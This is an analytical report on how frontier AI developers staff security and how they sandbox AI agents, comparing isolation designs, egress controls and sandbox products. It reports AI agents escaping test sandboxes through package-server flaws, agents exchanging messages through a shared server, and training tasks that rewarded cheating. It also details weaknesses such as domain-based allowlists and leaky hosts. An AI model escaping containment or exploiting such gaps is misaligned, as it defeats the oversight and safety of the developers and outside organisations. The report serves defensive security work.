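# Cybersecurity expertise at frontier AI developers and the security of their agents

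## What does it take to secure an AI agent, and which specialists know how?

Frontier AI developers are the few companies that train the most capable general AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. For years their models mostly produced text, and a person decided what to do with it. The companies now also run models as agents, which execute code, hold access keys and send traffic over networks. Keeping agents within set limits is a computer security problem, and that field has its own professions and decades of practice. During security tests in 2026, models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into the systems of outside organisations. Judging whether the developers employ enough people who know how to prevent such break-ins requires knowing what the work involves and who is trained to do it.

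### Agents and the limits around them

The term "agent" has no settled definition. Chhabra, Datta and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic AI Security*, list autonomy, planning, memory and tool use among an agent's characteristics. Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, borrow the programmer Simon Willison's shorter definition, that an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". A program called the runtime sends the model the task and a description of the available tools. The model answers with text, which may contain a request to run a command or open a file. The runtime carries out the request, adds the result to the conversation and calls the model again, until the task is complete or the loop reaches a step limit.

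The model alone can only produce text. It affects files and networks through ordinary software that people write and configure, and defenders can set limits in that software. Pirch and colleagues compare the arrangement to an operating system, with the model as an untrusted user and the runtime as the kernel, the core program that controls what everything else can access. A written instruction telling the model to stay out of a folder does not set such a limit, because only the model enforces it and later text can override it.

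A sandbox is an isolated computing environment. Most of the definitions on *Sandbox*, a glossary page from the US standards institute NIST, amount to a restricted space in which suspect software can reach only what it is authorised to reach. Egress is network traffic leaving that space, and egress control restricts what may leave and where it may go. An agent needs limits on both file and network access. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) explains that an agent with an open network could send private keys out, while one with free access to files could break out of the sandbox and open the network for itself. Under NIST's *least privilege* entry, a user, or a process acting for one, should get only the minimum access rights its task requires.

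A zero-day vulnerability is a software flaw that the vendor doesn't know about, so no patch exists. The usual protection is defence in depth, which uses several independent controls so that the failure of one does not expose the system. OpenAI drew this lesson in its August 2026 report on the break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI now advises organisations to assume that models may find unknown flaws, and to treat no single control as fully robust. The controls must actually be independent, because two firewalls that take their rules from the same settings file, for example, will both fail if that file is wrong.

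### Where the agents run

A developer's agents run in customers' products, in employees' daily work, and in training and evaluation. The protection around the model differs a good deal between these settings.

Products have the most safeguards. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, starts with network access off. On a customer's own machine, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the operating system enforces a sandbox that typically confines the agent to the current project folder, and an approval policy sets when the agent must stop and ask for permission. Codex also has classifiers, separate models that flag or block dangerous requests, and a system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions. A customer can have a second model review the agent's requests to go beyond the sandbox. This second model reviews only actions that would need approval anyway, not what the agent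 does inside the sandbox, so security there depends on the sandbox itself.

AI developers' employees use agents on the company's own code and infrastructure, sometimes with models that no customer has yet seen. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how the company monitors its internal coding agents after the fact and puts sandboxes or classifiers on the most autonomous uses. Changes to infrastructure code also go through an automated review before they take effect. Such safeguards are still changing. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long tasks that failed, during limited internal use, in ways the company's earlier tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access, then restored it in limited form with monitoring of whole sequences of actions and more control for the user.

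Models have the least protection around them during training and evaluation, partly on purpose, because a classifier that blocks exploits would spoil a test of whether a model can write a working one. OpenAI acknowledges that its research workloads often lack the safeguards of its products, and that its monitoring of models' written reasoning had focused on internal coding rather than research. Anthropic watched some high-risk evaluations as they ran but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. It found that it had been relying largely on the configuration of the test environment as its one layer of defence.

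After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI repeated a security evaluation with the instructions and surrounding software of its products in place. It found that these safeguards could reduce the models' tendency to attack infrastructure outside the task by a factor of more than 100. This is OpenAI's own preliminary figure from one evaluation. But if it's even roughly right, a research sandbox has to contain far more determined behaviour than a product sandbox normally does.

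### Installing packages without the internet

Suppose a developer asks an agent to repair a program that depends on packages, which are bundles of other people's code that programmers normally download from public registries on the internet. The agent can't run the program's tests without these packages, but its owner doesn't want it to have internet access.

One solution is to separate the two in time. OpenAI's *Cloud environments* describes how Codex's cloud version does this. The service creates a container (an isolated set of processes that shares the host's kernel) and copies the customer's code into it. A setup script with internet access then installs the packages. The agent starts after the script finishes and is offline by default. The setup script can use secrets, such as the password to a private registry, but the service removes them before the agent starts. Ordinary environment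 variables, which are in the same settings, stay in place for the whole task, so the agent can still read a key that the customer entered as a variable instead of a secret.

The arrangement works until the agent finds, partway through a task, that it needs another package. Then the task stalls or somebody opens the network. For customers who open it, OpenAI's *Agent internet access* describes an allowlist, a list of the only destinations permitted, with a preset for common dependencies, and advises keeping access to the minimum.

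Anthropic runs its cloud coding sessions in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. Its *Configure cloud environments* lists four levels of network access: none, trusted, custom and full. The default, trusted, is an allowlist that covers package registries, the code-hosting service GitHub and some cloud providers' software kits. Outbound internet traffic passes through a proxy, an intermediary server, which records the hostnames requested. The customer's real GitHub credentials stay outside the virtual machine. The agent uses a limited substitute, which a separate proxy checks and replaces with the real one. That proxy accepts changes only to the branch of code the agent is working on.

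Here the agent can fetch a package mid-task, but this requires trusting everything on the list. GitHub traffic and the connection to Anthropic's own service continue even at the level named "none". OpenAI warns that in its version, which also uses rules based on domain names, checking where a name leads reduces but does not remove the risk that a permitted name points to a forbidden address. Where that threat is realistic, it recommends a further control at a lower layer of the network.

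A third design puts a copy of the registries inside the company. In OpenAI's research environment, containers got software from an internal package server instead of contacting public registries directly. This design reduces direct contact with the outside and makes installation more reliable. But the sandbox can still reach a server that can reach the internet, so every flaw in that server becomes a flaw in the sandbox. In July 2026, agents got out through zero-day vulnerabilities in this server.

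I think each of these designs is reasonable for some people, but choosing among them takes someone who can identify what each one requires them to trust.

### The decisions and the people trained to make them

The package example involves at least six decisions. Most of them fit into one branch of security work or another, although job titles vary between companies and the boundaries between branches are loose.

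| Decision | What someone must settle in the package example | Specialism |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation from the host | Whether the agent's code shares a kernel with other work or gets its own virtual machine | Operating-system isolation |
| Network rules | Which destinations are open, what the default is, and which layers enforce it | Infrastructure and cloud security |
| Credentials | Whether a real key ever enters the sandbox, and how much it opens | Infrastructure and cloud security; product security for customers' keys |
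| Shared services | What else uses the package server, and whether it can reach the internet | Infrastructure and cloud security, with offensive security to test it |
| Logging | Which commands and connections to record, and how to keep the agent from altering the record | Detection and incident response |
| Stopping the run | Who may halt the agent, on what evidence, and how fast | Incident response, with authority from management |

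Specialists in operating-system isolation know what a program shares with the machine it runs on. Anthropic lists options for its coding agent that range from a sandbox around single commands to a separate virtual machine, and choosing between them requires knowing which flaws each would let through. Infrastructure and cloud security covers firewalls, identities and server permissions, including those of servers that nobody thinks of as part of a sandbox.

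Product security deals with what customers will do with a feature. Anthropic's coding agent used to ask permission for most operations, and Anthropic worried about "approval fatigue", in which people who are asked repeatedly pay less attention and click yes without reading. It therefore introduced sandboxing, which by its own count cut the prompts in internal use by 84 per cent.

Offensive security specialists, or red teams, attack their own organisation's systems with permission. Organisations need them because a design review mostly catches problems the reviewers thought of. Anthropic now asks outside evaluators to have the model under test probe the sandbox before an evaluation starts, under close supervision and without internet access. If the attempt fails, someone still has to judge whether the sandbox is sound or the attempt was poor.

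Detection and incident response means telling a real alert from noise and then acting on it. How staff act depends partly on rules. Under the procedure OpenAI adopted after the July incident, the most serious alerts page staff at any hour, and the company expects them to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI also committed to clarifying who has the authority to pause, isolate or restart affected systems.

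Pirch and colleagues give some reason to doubt that a capable general engineer could pick this up from the documentation. They tested four widely used open-source agents and found that several protections failed even against an attacker with modest means. In all four, the code that controlled access to files ran with the same privileges as the code that handled untrusted input, which operating-system designers learned long ago to avoid. They concluded that running such agents securely takes detailed knowledge of the system and careful configuration, and that established techniques could mitigate many of the flaws. The study covered agents that people install on their own machines and left out managed coding agents, whose environments are more tightly controlled. It is evidence that the relevant knowledge exists and that builders of agents do not always apply it, but it doesn't show how often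 frontier developers make the same mistakes.

### Other work that goes by the name of safety

Developers employ many people on "safety", but most of them don't work on security. Alignment research concerns what a model tries to do. Misuse prevention concerns what a user can get from the model, and its main tools are classifiers and refusals. Security, as used here, concerns what a running system can reach, whatever it or its user intends. In the case of the agent that cannot find its package, an alignment researcher wants the agent to report the problem and stop. A misuse team wants to block a customer who asks the agent to write malware. A security specialist wants to ensure that no workaround is available if the agent looks for one.

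The technology blogger Martin Alderson argues that training and classifiers succeed most of the time, whereas the fix for a known security flaw has to work every time. He suspects that people used to methods that usually work have applied the same standard to building sandboxes. He infers this from public statements, and he overstates the contrast a little, since intrusion detection has always missed some attacks and raised false alarms. But he seems to me right about individual barriers, because a network rule that holds 99 per cent of the time gives poor protection against an agent that can try thousands of times.

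The fields overlap. Anthropic attributes its 2026 incidents to both a failure of operational security and problems in how the models behaved. One of its remedies was a classifier that detects attempts to escape a test environment, blocks them and alerts a person. This applies a misuse team's technique to a security problem. Even so, having a large alignment department doesn't show that a developer has checked its network security.

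### What a shortage would mean

A shortage usually means too few people. The signs would be design reviews that wait for weeks and alerts that nobody opens, and hiring would help.

A company can also have many security staff but the wrong mix of skills. Ten experts in cloud identity will not be able to tell whether a kernel boundary is secure, and a good product-security team may know little about training clusters. Agents make the mix harder to get right. OpenAI concluded that recognising a misbehaving agent can require alignment, safety and security staff to work with the people who run the later stages of training.

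A developer may also have the right people but leave them unable to affect the decision, because of where they work or because they lack standing. Anthropic ran a company-wide effort to harden its defences from April 2026, but by its own account the effort missed evaluations, especially those run by third parties. Alderson doubts that hiring is the problem and asks whether anyone listens when security people call for a run to stop. His main example is less clear than he suggests. When an alert in June 2026 led OpenAI's responders to a security evaluation, the on-call response staff themselves advised that the run need not stop. They may have felt unable to say otherwise, or they may not have known enough about agents to see how serious the alert was. OpenAI's account fits either explanation, and the two would need quite different remedies.

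Headcount is therefore only a partial measure of whether a developer can secure its agents. Security also depends on whether each of the six decisions, everywhere the developer runs agents, falls to someone with the right training, enough time to examine it and the authority to change the outcome.

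## How many security specialists do frontier developers employ, compared with other firms?

In May 2025, 5.2 per cent of Anthropic's employees worked in security or closely related roles. Anthropic reported this figure itself, which makes it better evidence than counts of job advertisements, but it covers one company at one date and includes people who aren't security specialists. OpenAI's job advertisements describe what its security teams do but don't give their size. On this evidence, Anthropic had a substantial security staff in 2025, but we can't tell whether either company employs more or fewer specialists, for its size, than a bank or a large software firm. Most of the available figures count different kinds of people, so they don't allow a fair comparison.

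### Anthropic's 5.2 per cent

Anthropic gave the figure in its report on activating its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections. It designed these for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Some of the protections limit what users can get from such a model. The rest, called the ASL-3 Security Standard, protect the model's weights, the trained numbers that determine how it behaves. Anyone who stole the weights could run the model without the developer's monitoring or safeguards.

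Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the company's voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks, took effect on 14 May 2025. In it, Anthropic expected the standard to require "roughly 5-10% of employees being dedicated to security and security-adjacent work", but did not explain how it arrived at that range. The ASL-3 report treats this expectation as a commitment and counts 5.2 per cent as meeting it.

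That is close to the bottom of the range. In a company of 1,000 people, 5.2 per cent is 52, two more than the minimum. The commitment is only to "roughly" that range, so losing three people would hardly have broken it. But with so small a margin, whether the company meets the minimum could depend on who counts as "security-adjacent".

The passage on staffing doesn't list the adjacent roles. A summary table later in the same report doesn't mention them at all and gives security staff as 5.2 per cent of all employees, so someone who read only the table would take them all for specialists. If, for illustration, one in three of the security staff worked in an adjacent role, the share of employees whose main job is protecting systems from intrusion would be about 3.5 per cent.

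A recruitment guide in Anthropic's name gives some idea of how broad the company's security work is, but it is weak evidence about the company's structure because it is not on Anthropic's website and its publisher is unconfirmed. The guide lists compliance and "IT & Corporate" alongside application security, infrastructure security, and detection and response. Its longer descriptions include running a bug bounty (payments to outsiders who report flaws), signing software builds, writing cryptographic libraries and checking server firmware.

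Only the description of the team that manages identities and secrets mentions controls for running agents. Two other teams do work that bears directly on sandboxes. The infrastructure team controls egress and hardens containers, and the operating-system engineers work on isolation in the kernel. The rest of the department's work is necessary, and some of it limits what an escaped agent could reach. But if the guide is accurate, only a fraction of the 5.2 per cent would have the training to judge whether a sandbox is sound.

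### What became of the estimate

Version 3 of the policy drops the 5–10 per cent range. Anthropic (2026) describes version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, as a comprehensive rewrite. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, does not specify a share of staff for security.

Earlier editions attached a specific list of required controls to each safety level, and the estimate was one item in such a list. In an appendix to version 3.4, Anthropic says it now considers these lists "overly rigid" for future levels of capability, and prefers to set out what argument a developer should be able to make about the risk from its systems. The appendix does not mention staffing, but Anthropic probably dropped the estimate for the same reason.

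There is a reasonable case for dropping the target for security's share of staff. The share measures only staffing, so a company can raise it without closing any security gaps, for instance by moving its IT department under the head of security. The target can also penalise a team that needs fewer people because it has automated its routine work well.

The drawback is that outsiders no longer have a number they can follow from year to year. In both versions, a named officer oversees "the allocation of sufficient resources", but version 3.4 doesn't indicate how much would be sufficient. Anthropic now publishes Risk Reports every three to six months. These must describe its security measures and discuss how well they work, but they don't have to cover staffing.

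Security teams have reasons to keep some things private. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026), a public list of goals, omits some details partly to avoid revealing too much about current protections to attackers. That is a good reason to withhold a network diagram or the rules that trigger an alert, but a much weaker reason to withhold the share of staff who work on security, which would give an attacker almost no help in deciding where to look. Anthropic published its share in 2025 in a document that also described several of its controls.

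### The boundaries of OpenAI's security department

Counting OpenAI's security specialists would require the same care. OpenAI's job advertisement *Security Engineer, Infrastructure Security* describes a Security team that protects the company's technology, people and products. An undated biography from the National Cryptologic Foundation lists Matt Knight as OpenAI's chief information security officer, responsible for security, privacy and IT engineering and research. His teams also study how AI can help defenders, and his programme includes grants for outside researchers.

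Counting everyone in such an organisation would overstate its strength against intrusion. The total would include a person who manages employees' laptops and a privacy engineer who deals with deleted customer data. It might also include a researcher who measures how well models find software flaws, and who could know a great deal about attacks but have no part in protecting OpenAI's own servers.

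A departmental total can also leave out people who do security work. In spring 2026, Anthropic froze changes to its production training environments for about a month while its environment quality and monitoring teams rebuilt the software behind them. The environments' problems included misconfigurations and tasks that rewarded cheating. Finding misconfigurations is close to security work, but the people who do it may work in a research department. Counting them could change a company's published share of security staff without changing how well it is protected.

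A count by task would be more useful than a count by department. For agents, that means counting the people who spend most of their time on the six decisions in the package example. That number will be smaller than the headline share suggests, but Anthropic's figure doesn't show how much smaller.

### What job advertisements can show

Help Net Security's *OpenAI and Anthropic are pulling in different directions* reports on a July 2026 study of about 1,080 open jobs of every kind, roughly 670 at OpenAI and a bit over 400 at Anthropic. The article gives no separate count for security jobs, so the larger number at OpenAI doesn't show that OpenAI was hiring more security specialists.

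The study inferred each company's direction from its job advertisements. According to the study, OpenAI was recruiting for computing infrastructure, government partnerships, developer tools, and trust and safety. Anthropic's vacancies covered research and security, with a focus on how models behave and on threats from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. This is a sensible use of the data because a vacancy usually means the post has an approved budget. The study made no equivalent count for other developers, partly because they publish their vacancies in such different ways.

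Vacancies show that a company intends to hire security specialists, but not how many it already employs. A security team of 100 with 20 open posts may be growing to 120, or it may be replacing 20 people who left. One advertisement may also stand for several hires, and some companies leave an advertisement up permanently to collect applications.

Slow hiring also raises the number of vacancies. When a company opens posts at a steady rate, the number open at any time is about the number it opens each month multiplied by the number of months it takes to fill one. A company that opens ten security posts a month and fills each in two months will have about 20 open. If filling each takes six months, it will have about 60, although it plans to hire the same number of people. A long list of security vacancies can therefore be a sign of weakness, but an outsider can't tell whether it is without knowing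 the size of the team and how long each post has been open.

OpenAI's *Global Detection and Response Lead* advertises for someone to "own and scale" the company's work on detecting and responding to attacks. It shows that OpenAI considers this a senior job and expects the function to grow. It doesn't show that nobody was leading the work when the advertisement appeared, and the advertised post doesn't count as existing capacity.

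### When "security" means preventing misuse

The word "security" is also ambiguous. The OECD's *Anthropic Hires AI Safety Experts to Prevent Catastrophic Misuse*, an entry in a database of AI incidents and hazards, reports that Anthropic was hiring 32 "AI safety and security specialists". According to the summary, which is labelled as AI-generated, their purpose is to prevent people from using models for nuclear weapons, explosives, cybercrime and fraud. The database lists the entry under digital security, among other headings.

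That is mostly misuse prevention, and an expert on explosives will not usually know whether a package server lets an agent reach the internet. The summary also describes hiring in progress, so the 32 may have been vacancies rather than filled posts.

An error of this size would make a company at the bottom of Anthropic's old range appear to be well inside it, even though no more people were working on its networks or sandboxes. In a company of 1,000 with 52 people in security roles, for example, also counting 32 misuse specialists would raise the apparent share from 5.2 to 8.4 per cent.

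### From a share to a number of people

Converting a percentage into a team size requires the number of employees on the same date. The table shows this conversion for four round company sizes, which are illustrations, not estimates of how many people work at Anthropic or OpenAI.

| Total employees | Bottom of Anthropic's range (5%) | Anthropic's May 2025 share (5.2%) | Top of Anthropic's range (10%) |
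|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50 | 52 | 100 |
| 2,500 | 125 | 130 | 250 |
| 5,000 | 250 | 260 | 500 |
| 10,000 | 500 | 520 | 1,000 |

The range is wide enough that two companies of 5,000 people could both meet it while one had twice as many security staff as the other. Applying the table to OpenAI's headcount would show how large its security team would be if it followed Anthropic's estimate, but that isn't evidence of the team's actual size.

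The calculation for Anthropic is most reliable for May 2025. Applying 5.2 per cent to a 2026 headcount would assume that security hiring had kept pace with the rest of the company. It may have, but the share could equally have risen after a deliberate effort to hire security staff or fallen during a burst of commercial hiring.

### Comparing the share with other firms

Some benchmarks from other industries give security staff as a share of all employees, while others give the number per software developer. The same companies can rank quite differently on the two measures.

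Suppose an AI developer and a bank each have 1,000 employees and 52 security staff, but 600 people write software at the AI developer and 150 at the bank. The two companies have the same number of security staff per employee. Per 100 people who write software, the AI developer has about nine security staff and the bank about 35. The per-employee ratio is more informative if security staff mostly protect employees' accounts and laptops, and the ratio to people who write software is more informative if they mostly review code. Neither ratio accounts for the number of agents or how much access they have.

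Survey averages also depend on how they are calculated. Suppose a survey covers two firms, one with 10 security staff among 100 employees and the other with 100 among 10,000. The average of the two firms' shares is 5.5 per cent, but dividing their total security staff by their total employees gives about 1.1 per cent. Anthropic's 5.2 per cent is slightly below the first figure and nearly five times the second.

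A small company may also need a larger share of its staff in security to do the same work. Keeping one person on duty day and night takes 168 hours a week, which is more than four people working 40 hours each, before holidays and illness. Companies of 500 and 50,000 people both need that cover, but it takes up a far larger share of the smaller company's staff. A small developer with a higher share of security staff than a large bank may therefore not be better protected.

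Totals from very large firms are harder still to use. Microsoft, for example, sells security products, so its total for security staff could include people who build those products for customers. A large bank may have fraud investigators in the same department as network defenders. Some companies buy much of their monitoring from outside suppliers, whose staff are not included in the company's headcount. Before comparing any of these totals with Anthropic's share, one would have to separate out the people who protect the company's own systems.

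### Standalone developers and those with a parent

OpenAI and Anthropic have to employ most of their own security staff. Google and Meta are much larger companies, and their AI researchers can share a sign-on system, incident responders and hardware specialists with the rest of the business. An AI unit at either company could have very few security people of its own and still be well protected.

When an AI developer is part of a larger company, counting only the AI unit's own security specialists would understate the expertise it can draw on. Dividing the parent's whole security staff by the number of AI researchers would greatly overstate it, because most of those specialists look after other systems. The parent's size helps most where the AI unit uses the parent's standard systems, and less where researchers have exceptions from the usual rules or run machines that central staff don't manage.

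Standalone developers also benefit from other companies' specialists, because they rent computing from cloud providers. The recruitment guide in Anthropic's name lists Google's and Amazon's clouds among the technology the company uses. A cloud provider's security staff protect the buildings, the physical machines and the software that separates one customer from another. The customer normally decides which accounts can reach which data and what traffic may leave. If the developer lets an agent connect to a destination it shouldn't, the provider's thousands of employees will not necessarily notice, since the rule may look like an ordinary choice by a customer.

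The fairest way to compare a standalone developer with one that has a parent company would be to count the people responsible for a particular system, rather than use company-wide ratios. For a training cluster, that means everyone who sets its network rules, answers its alerts or tests it.

### Why an ordinary share may be too small

Frontier developers might have too few security staff even if a survey showed that they employ the same proportion as other technology firms, partly because of who wants to attack them. Anthropic made its 5–10 per cent estimate for a standard meant to protect against activists, criminal groups, corporate spies, ordinary insiders and state programmes that attack broadly. That standard did not cover state programmes that specifically target the company, or about ten other groups with comparable resources.

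Version 2.2 also narrowed the standard slightly by excluding all sophisticated insiders, meaning people who have or can request access to systems that process the weights. Anthropic argued that the models of the time did not warrant protection against them. A higher level, ASL-4, was to cover theft by states, but Anthropic left the details for a later update and gave no staffing estimate.

The old range was an estimate for an easier security problem than the one Anthropic now has. For AI systems able to automate the work of top research teams, Anthropic now recommends that the whole industry reach roughly level 4 on a security scale from the research organisation RAND. At that level, even well-resourced and well-staffed attackers should be unlikely to get at the models. Anthropic has not said that its current models are that capable, but by April 2026 it had judged its Mythos model capable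 enough to attract well-resourced attackers.

The number of specialists doesn't necessarily have to rise in proportion, because some controls take a lot of work to introduce but little extra work to extend to each new machine. As a result of Anthropic's 2026 effort, for example, its computing clusters now block all outbound traffic by default, and this rule covers new machines as easily as old ones. Exceptions need continuing attention, because each team that wants a new destination opened has to make a case, and someone has to judge it.

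Fast growth weakens a security team even when its share of the company's staff stays the same. If a company doubles in a year and keeps 5.2 per cent of its staff in security, at least half of its security specialists will have joined within the year. Even excellent recruits will not yet know the company's systems well enough to say, for example, which old server still has access to everything. The specialists who do know will spend part of their time interviewing candidates and training recruits.

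Security work can also grow faster than the company. In October 2024, Anthropic planned for its security team to review infrastructure changes. If changes triple while the team doubles, each reviewer has 50% more to check. According to Anthropic, by spring 2026 its exposure was "growing faster than our defenses", partly because of the pace of new infrastructure, and it temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work.

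That decision is better evidence of whether staffing was adequate than the 5.2 per cent figure. A company would be unlikely to interrupt its product work on that scale if its existing security staff could have done the job in time. But the need for extra staff may have been temporary. Any firm needs more people while it replaces old systems company-wide, and Anthropic set conditions that each team had to meet before returning to its previous work.

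Agents add to the work of security staff, but employee ratios don't count them. A company of 1,000 with 52 security staff has one for about every 19 employees. If each employee also runs five agents, there are 6,000 people and agents with some kind of access, or about 115 for each member of the security staff, who still make up 5.2 per cent of employees. Not every agent needs individual attention, since the right defaults can cover thousands of them. But Anthropic found that its own use of agents had outgrown access and monitoring methods built for a different scale.

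The direction of the threat has also changed. When Anthropic prepared ASL-3, it considered six main routes of attack, including stolen laptops, compromised software suppliers and flaws in cloud services. The list focuses on people trying to steal the model weights. By August 2026, Anthropic was also naming its own models as a danger to its systems, since they might break out of them. Security staff at most firms prepare for the occasional dishonest employee, but those at an AI developer must also prepare for a capable program that the company deliberately directs to carry out attacks in tests repeated many thousands of times.

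Some of those tests take place on other organisations' machines, where the share of the developer's staff who work in security is least informative. The incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 happened in an outside evaluator's environment, where someone had left internet access open by mistake. Anthropic says its internal security did not contribute. If that is right, doubling its security department would not have prevented the incidents unless some of the new staff had been assigned to check the evaluator's settings.

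## What does specialist knowledge change in the design of a sandbox?

A general engineer can build a sandbox that passes the obvious test, in which the agent's code runs but can't open a website. A security specialist also asks what the agent can still reach, what those things can reach in turn, and what protection would remain if any one part had a flaw. The answers affect which software the team picks and how the team configures it.

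The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) classifies isolation along three axes in its guidance on sandboxes: which tools the model gets, how well the environment protects the host machine underneath, and what the model can contact over the network. A sandbox can be strong on one axis and useless on another. For example, an agent in a well-built virtual machine with an open internet connection can reach other people's systems without escaping the virtual machine.

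### What the agent's code shares with the host

A program opens a file or a network connection by making a system call, which is a request to the kernel. Linux has more than 300 system calls, and the kernel code that handles any of them may contain a flaw.

An ordinary container shares the host's kernel, so an agent that can trigger a serious flaw in that kernel may gain control of the host and every other container on it. Containers are popular because they start quickly, use little memory and run almost any Linux program.

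A hardened container still shares the host's kernel but lets fewer requests reach it. Its owner can filter system calls, remove administrative privileges and cap the number of processes. The main drawback is the work needed to find out what the agent's task requires. If the filter is too strict, builds fail for reasons that are hard to trace, and someone on a deadline may turn the filter off.

gVisor, a sandbox from Google, puts a second kernel between the agent and the host. This kernel is itself an ordinary program. It answers most calls on its own and passes only a limited set to the real kernel. The cost is compatibility, since programs that rely on certain newer Linux features get an error.

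A virtual machine has its own complete kernel. An agent that takes over that kernel still has to get past the monitor, the program on the host that simulates the machine's hardware. A microVM is a stripped-down virtual machine that simulates few devices, so there is less code to attack. Virtual machines use more memory, and each contains another kernel to keep patched. They also need processor support that rented servers don't always offer.

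How strong the isolation should be depends on what the agent will do. A hardened container may be enough for an agent that formats documents, but a test of whether a model can break into computers should run in the strongest isolation available. AISI's tools offer virtual machines for high-risk evaluations, and Anthropic moved its high-risk security tests to stronger isolation after the incidents it disclosed in July 2026.

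### Five sandbox products compared

Andronchik and Lokhmakov (2026), in *AI Code Sandboxes*, compared five products that run AI-generated code. They installed each product with its default settings on the same physical server, and used public records to trace its history of flaws and fixes. They assumed an operator running untrusted code on its own machines, which is closer to a developer's evaluation cluster than to a service shared by many customers. The brackets below name each product's engine, the software that isolates the code.

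| Product | Type | Risky features reachable (of 14) | Host details leaked (of 28 checks) | Engine flaws published in 24 months (escape type) | Engine version by default |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gVisor (runsc) | Second kernel | 5 | 2 | 3 (0) | Current |
| e2b, self-hosted (Firecracker) | MicroVM | 7 | 0 | 2 (2) | Unchanged for 399 days |
| microsandbox (libkrun) | MicroVM | 11 | 0 | 0 (0) | Updated every 1–3 months |
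| daytona (runc) | Container | 11 | 10 | 4 (4) | Current |
| arrakis (Cloud Hypervisor) | MicroVM | 12 | 1 | 2 (1) | Unchanged for at least 471 days |

The "risky features" are system calls, devices and special files linked to known families of attack. Andronchik and Lokhmakov stress that being able to reach a feature is different from being able to exploit it. Two sandboxes with the same count can also expose the host differently. microsandbox and daytona both score 11, but in daytona the host's own kernel handles those features, while in microsandbox a separate kernel inside the virtual machine handles them. An agent that exploited a flaw in that inner kernel would still be inside the virtual machine.

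arrakis has the worst score although it is a microVM. By default it gives ordinary programs inside the sandbox access to an interface for creating further virtual machines, which few coding tasks need. A reviewer would ask whether anyone had meant to leave it open, and the study's authors couldn't tell.

The leaks also need interpretation. All ten of daytona's leaks come from sharing the host's kernel or disks, and they include disk serial numbers, which identify a particular machine. arrakis leaks only the processor's name, which a setting can hide. An agent can't escape through leaks of this kind, but it can learn a lot from them about where it is. When AISI let an agent explore an environment with no outside access except through internal proxies, the agent identified the institute, the operator's full name and part of the cloud infrastructure.

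In the two years to 20 May 2026, the five engines had 11 published flaws between them, while the Linux kernel had about 3,500. Most of the kernel flaws will be irrelevant to any given sandbox, but a container is exposed to every one that an ordinary program can trigger. gVisor's second kernel prevents sandboxed programs from reaching most of those.

Firecracker shows that a small attack surface isn't enough to secure a sandbox. Its monitor is allowed to make only 55 kinds of system call, the tightest limit in the study, while the default filter in Docker, a widely used container system, allows 361 unconditionally. Yet both of Firecracker's recent flaws could let code affect the host, because they were in Firecracker's own software, and filtering system calls doesn't fix bugs there. Neither flaw had a published exploit that took over the host completely.

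#### Old versions of good engines

Sandboxes differed most in how quickly they were patched. The makers of Firecracker, Cloud Hypervisor and runc nearly always released a fix on the day they announced a flaw. gVisor's makers fixed four recent flaws between 165 and 458 days before the flaws had public entries. The delays arose when products kept using old versions of these engines.

arrakis had stayed on one version of Cloud Hypervisor while 12 newer releases came out, two of which repaired serious flaws. e2b's self-hosted edition had stayed on one version of Firecracker for 399 days. The age of a version overstates the danger somewhat, because the risk rises most once a flaw and its fix are public. For e2b's more serious missing fix, that had been at least 44 days, which is still a long time when the flaw could open a way to the host.

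daytona was up to date if the operator followed its installation instructions. An operator who installed the engine from Ubuntu's archive instead would have received a version with three known escape flaws, because Ubuntu had judged the repairs too intrusive to add to its older package. Andronchik and Lokhmakov had themselves first assumed that daytona used Ubuntu's package, and corrected this after checking its documentation. It is an easy mistake to make, and an inventory that lists only product names would not reveal it.

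For hostile code, the type of isolation arrakis uses probably makes it a better choice than daytona, but only if someone also takes responsibility for updates.

#### One setting that removes four layers

The study also checked whether operators could add standard Linux protections to each product. Daytona's code always starts containers in "privileged" mode, which disables four protections: the system-call filter, a second set of access rules, the mapping of the container's administrator to an ordinary user on the host, and a ban on programs gaining extra privileges. An operator can't restore them without changing the product.

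Someone working from a checklist could count four protections that Docker supports as four separate layers, but an experienced reviewer would look for the single setting that controls all four.

Andronchik and Lokhmakov decline to rank the products overall. By their criteria, only gVisor qualified without reservations on resistance to escape, and no product qualified fully on all four questions. The results come from one server on one date, and a single product update could change several of them. This first part of the study leaves out network egress and the handling of secrets, so it covers the host side of a sandbox far better than the network side. Four principles help fill that gap.

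### Permitted services that lead outside

An internal service that the sandbox is permitted to reach can become an indirect route out, as OpenAI's package server did in 2026. The rule that denies the sandbox outside access may still work as written, but preventing the agent from using the server as an intermediary depends on the server's own software, which its makers probably designed to deliver packages rather than to contain an agent.

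A reviewer maps every destination the sandbox is allowed to contact and what each of those can contact. The map should include services that are often forgotten, such as domain name lookup and log collection. For each service, the reviewer checks whether a caller can make it fetch something, and whether a caller can store something there for others to read.

The usual way to secure a package server is to remove its internet access. A separate machine that no agent can contact downloads approved packages and copies them to the server. The server should also be read-only for agents, because if it accepts files, supposedly separate agents can use it to exchange messages, as agents at OpenAI did. Both changes inconvenience researchers, who have to wait when they need a new package.

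The connection to the model needs the same attention. Anthropic now asks outside evaluators to make this the only outside connection allowed by default, and to keep the keys for it outside the sandbox. An agent without a key can't connect to the model from somewhere else.

### Rules that depend on what the agent controls

A limit on an agent has to rely on facts that the agent can't change, but many common controls don't. Rules based on domain names, for example, are unreliable if software inside the sandbox decides which address a name leads to. Alderson found this weakness in accounts of one OpenAI sandbox, and argues that a list enforced on text the contained program controls "isn't an allowlist". A firewall outside the sandbox avoids this weakness by checking the destination address instead of the name.

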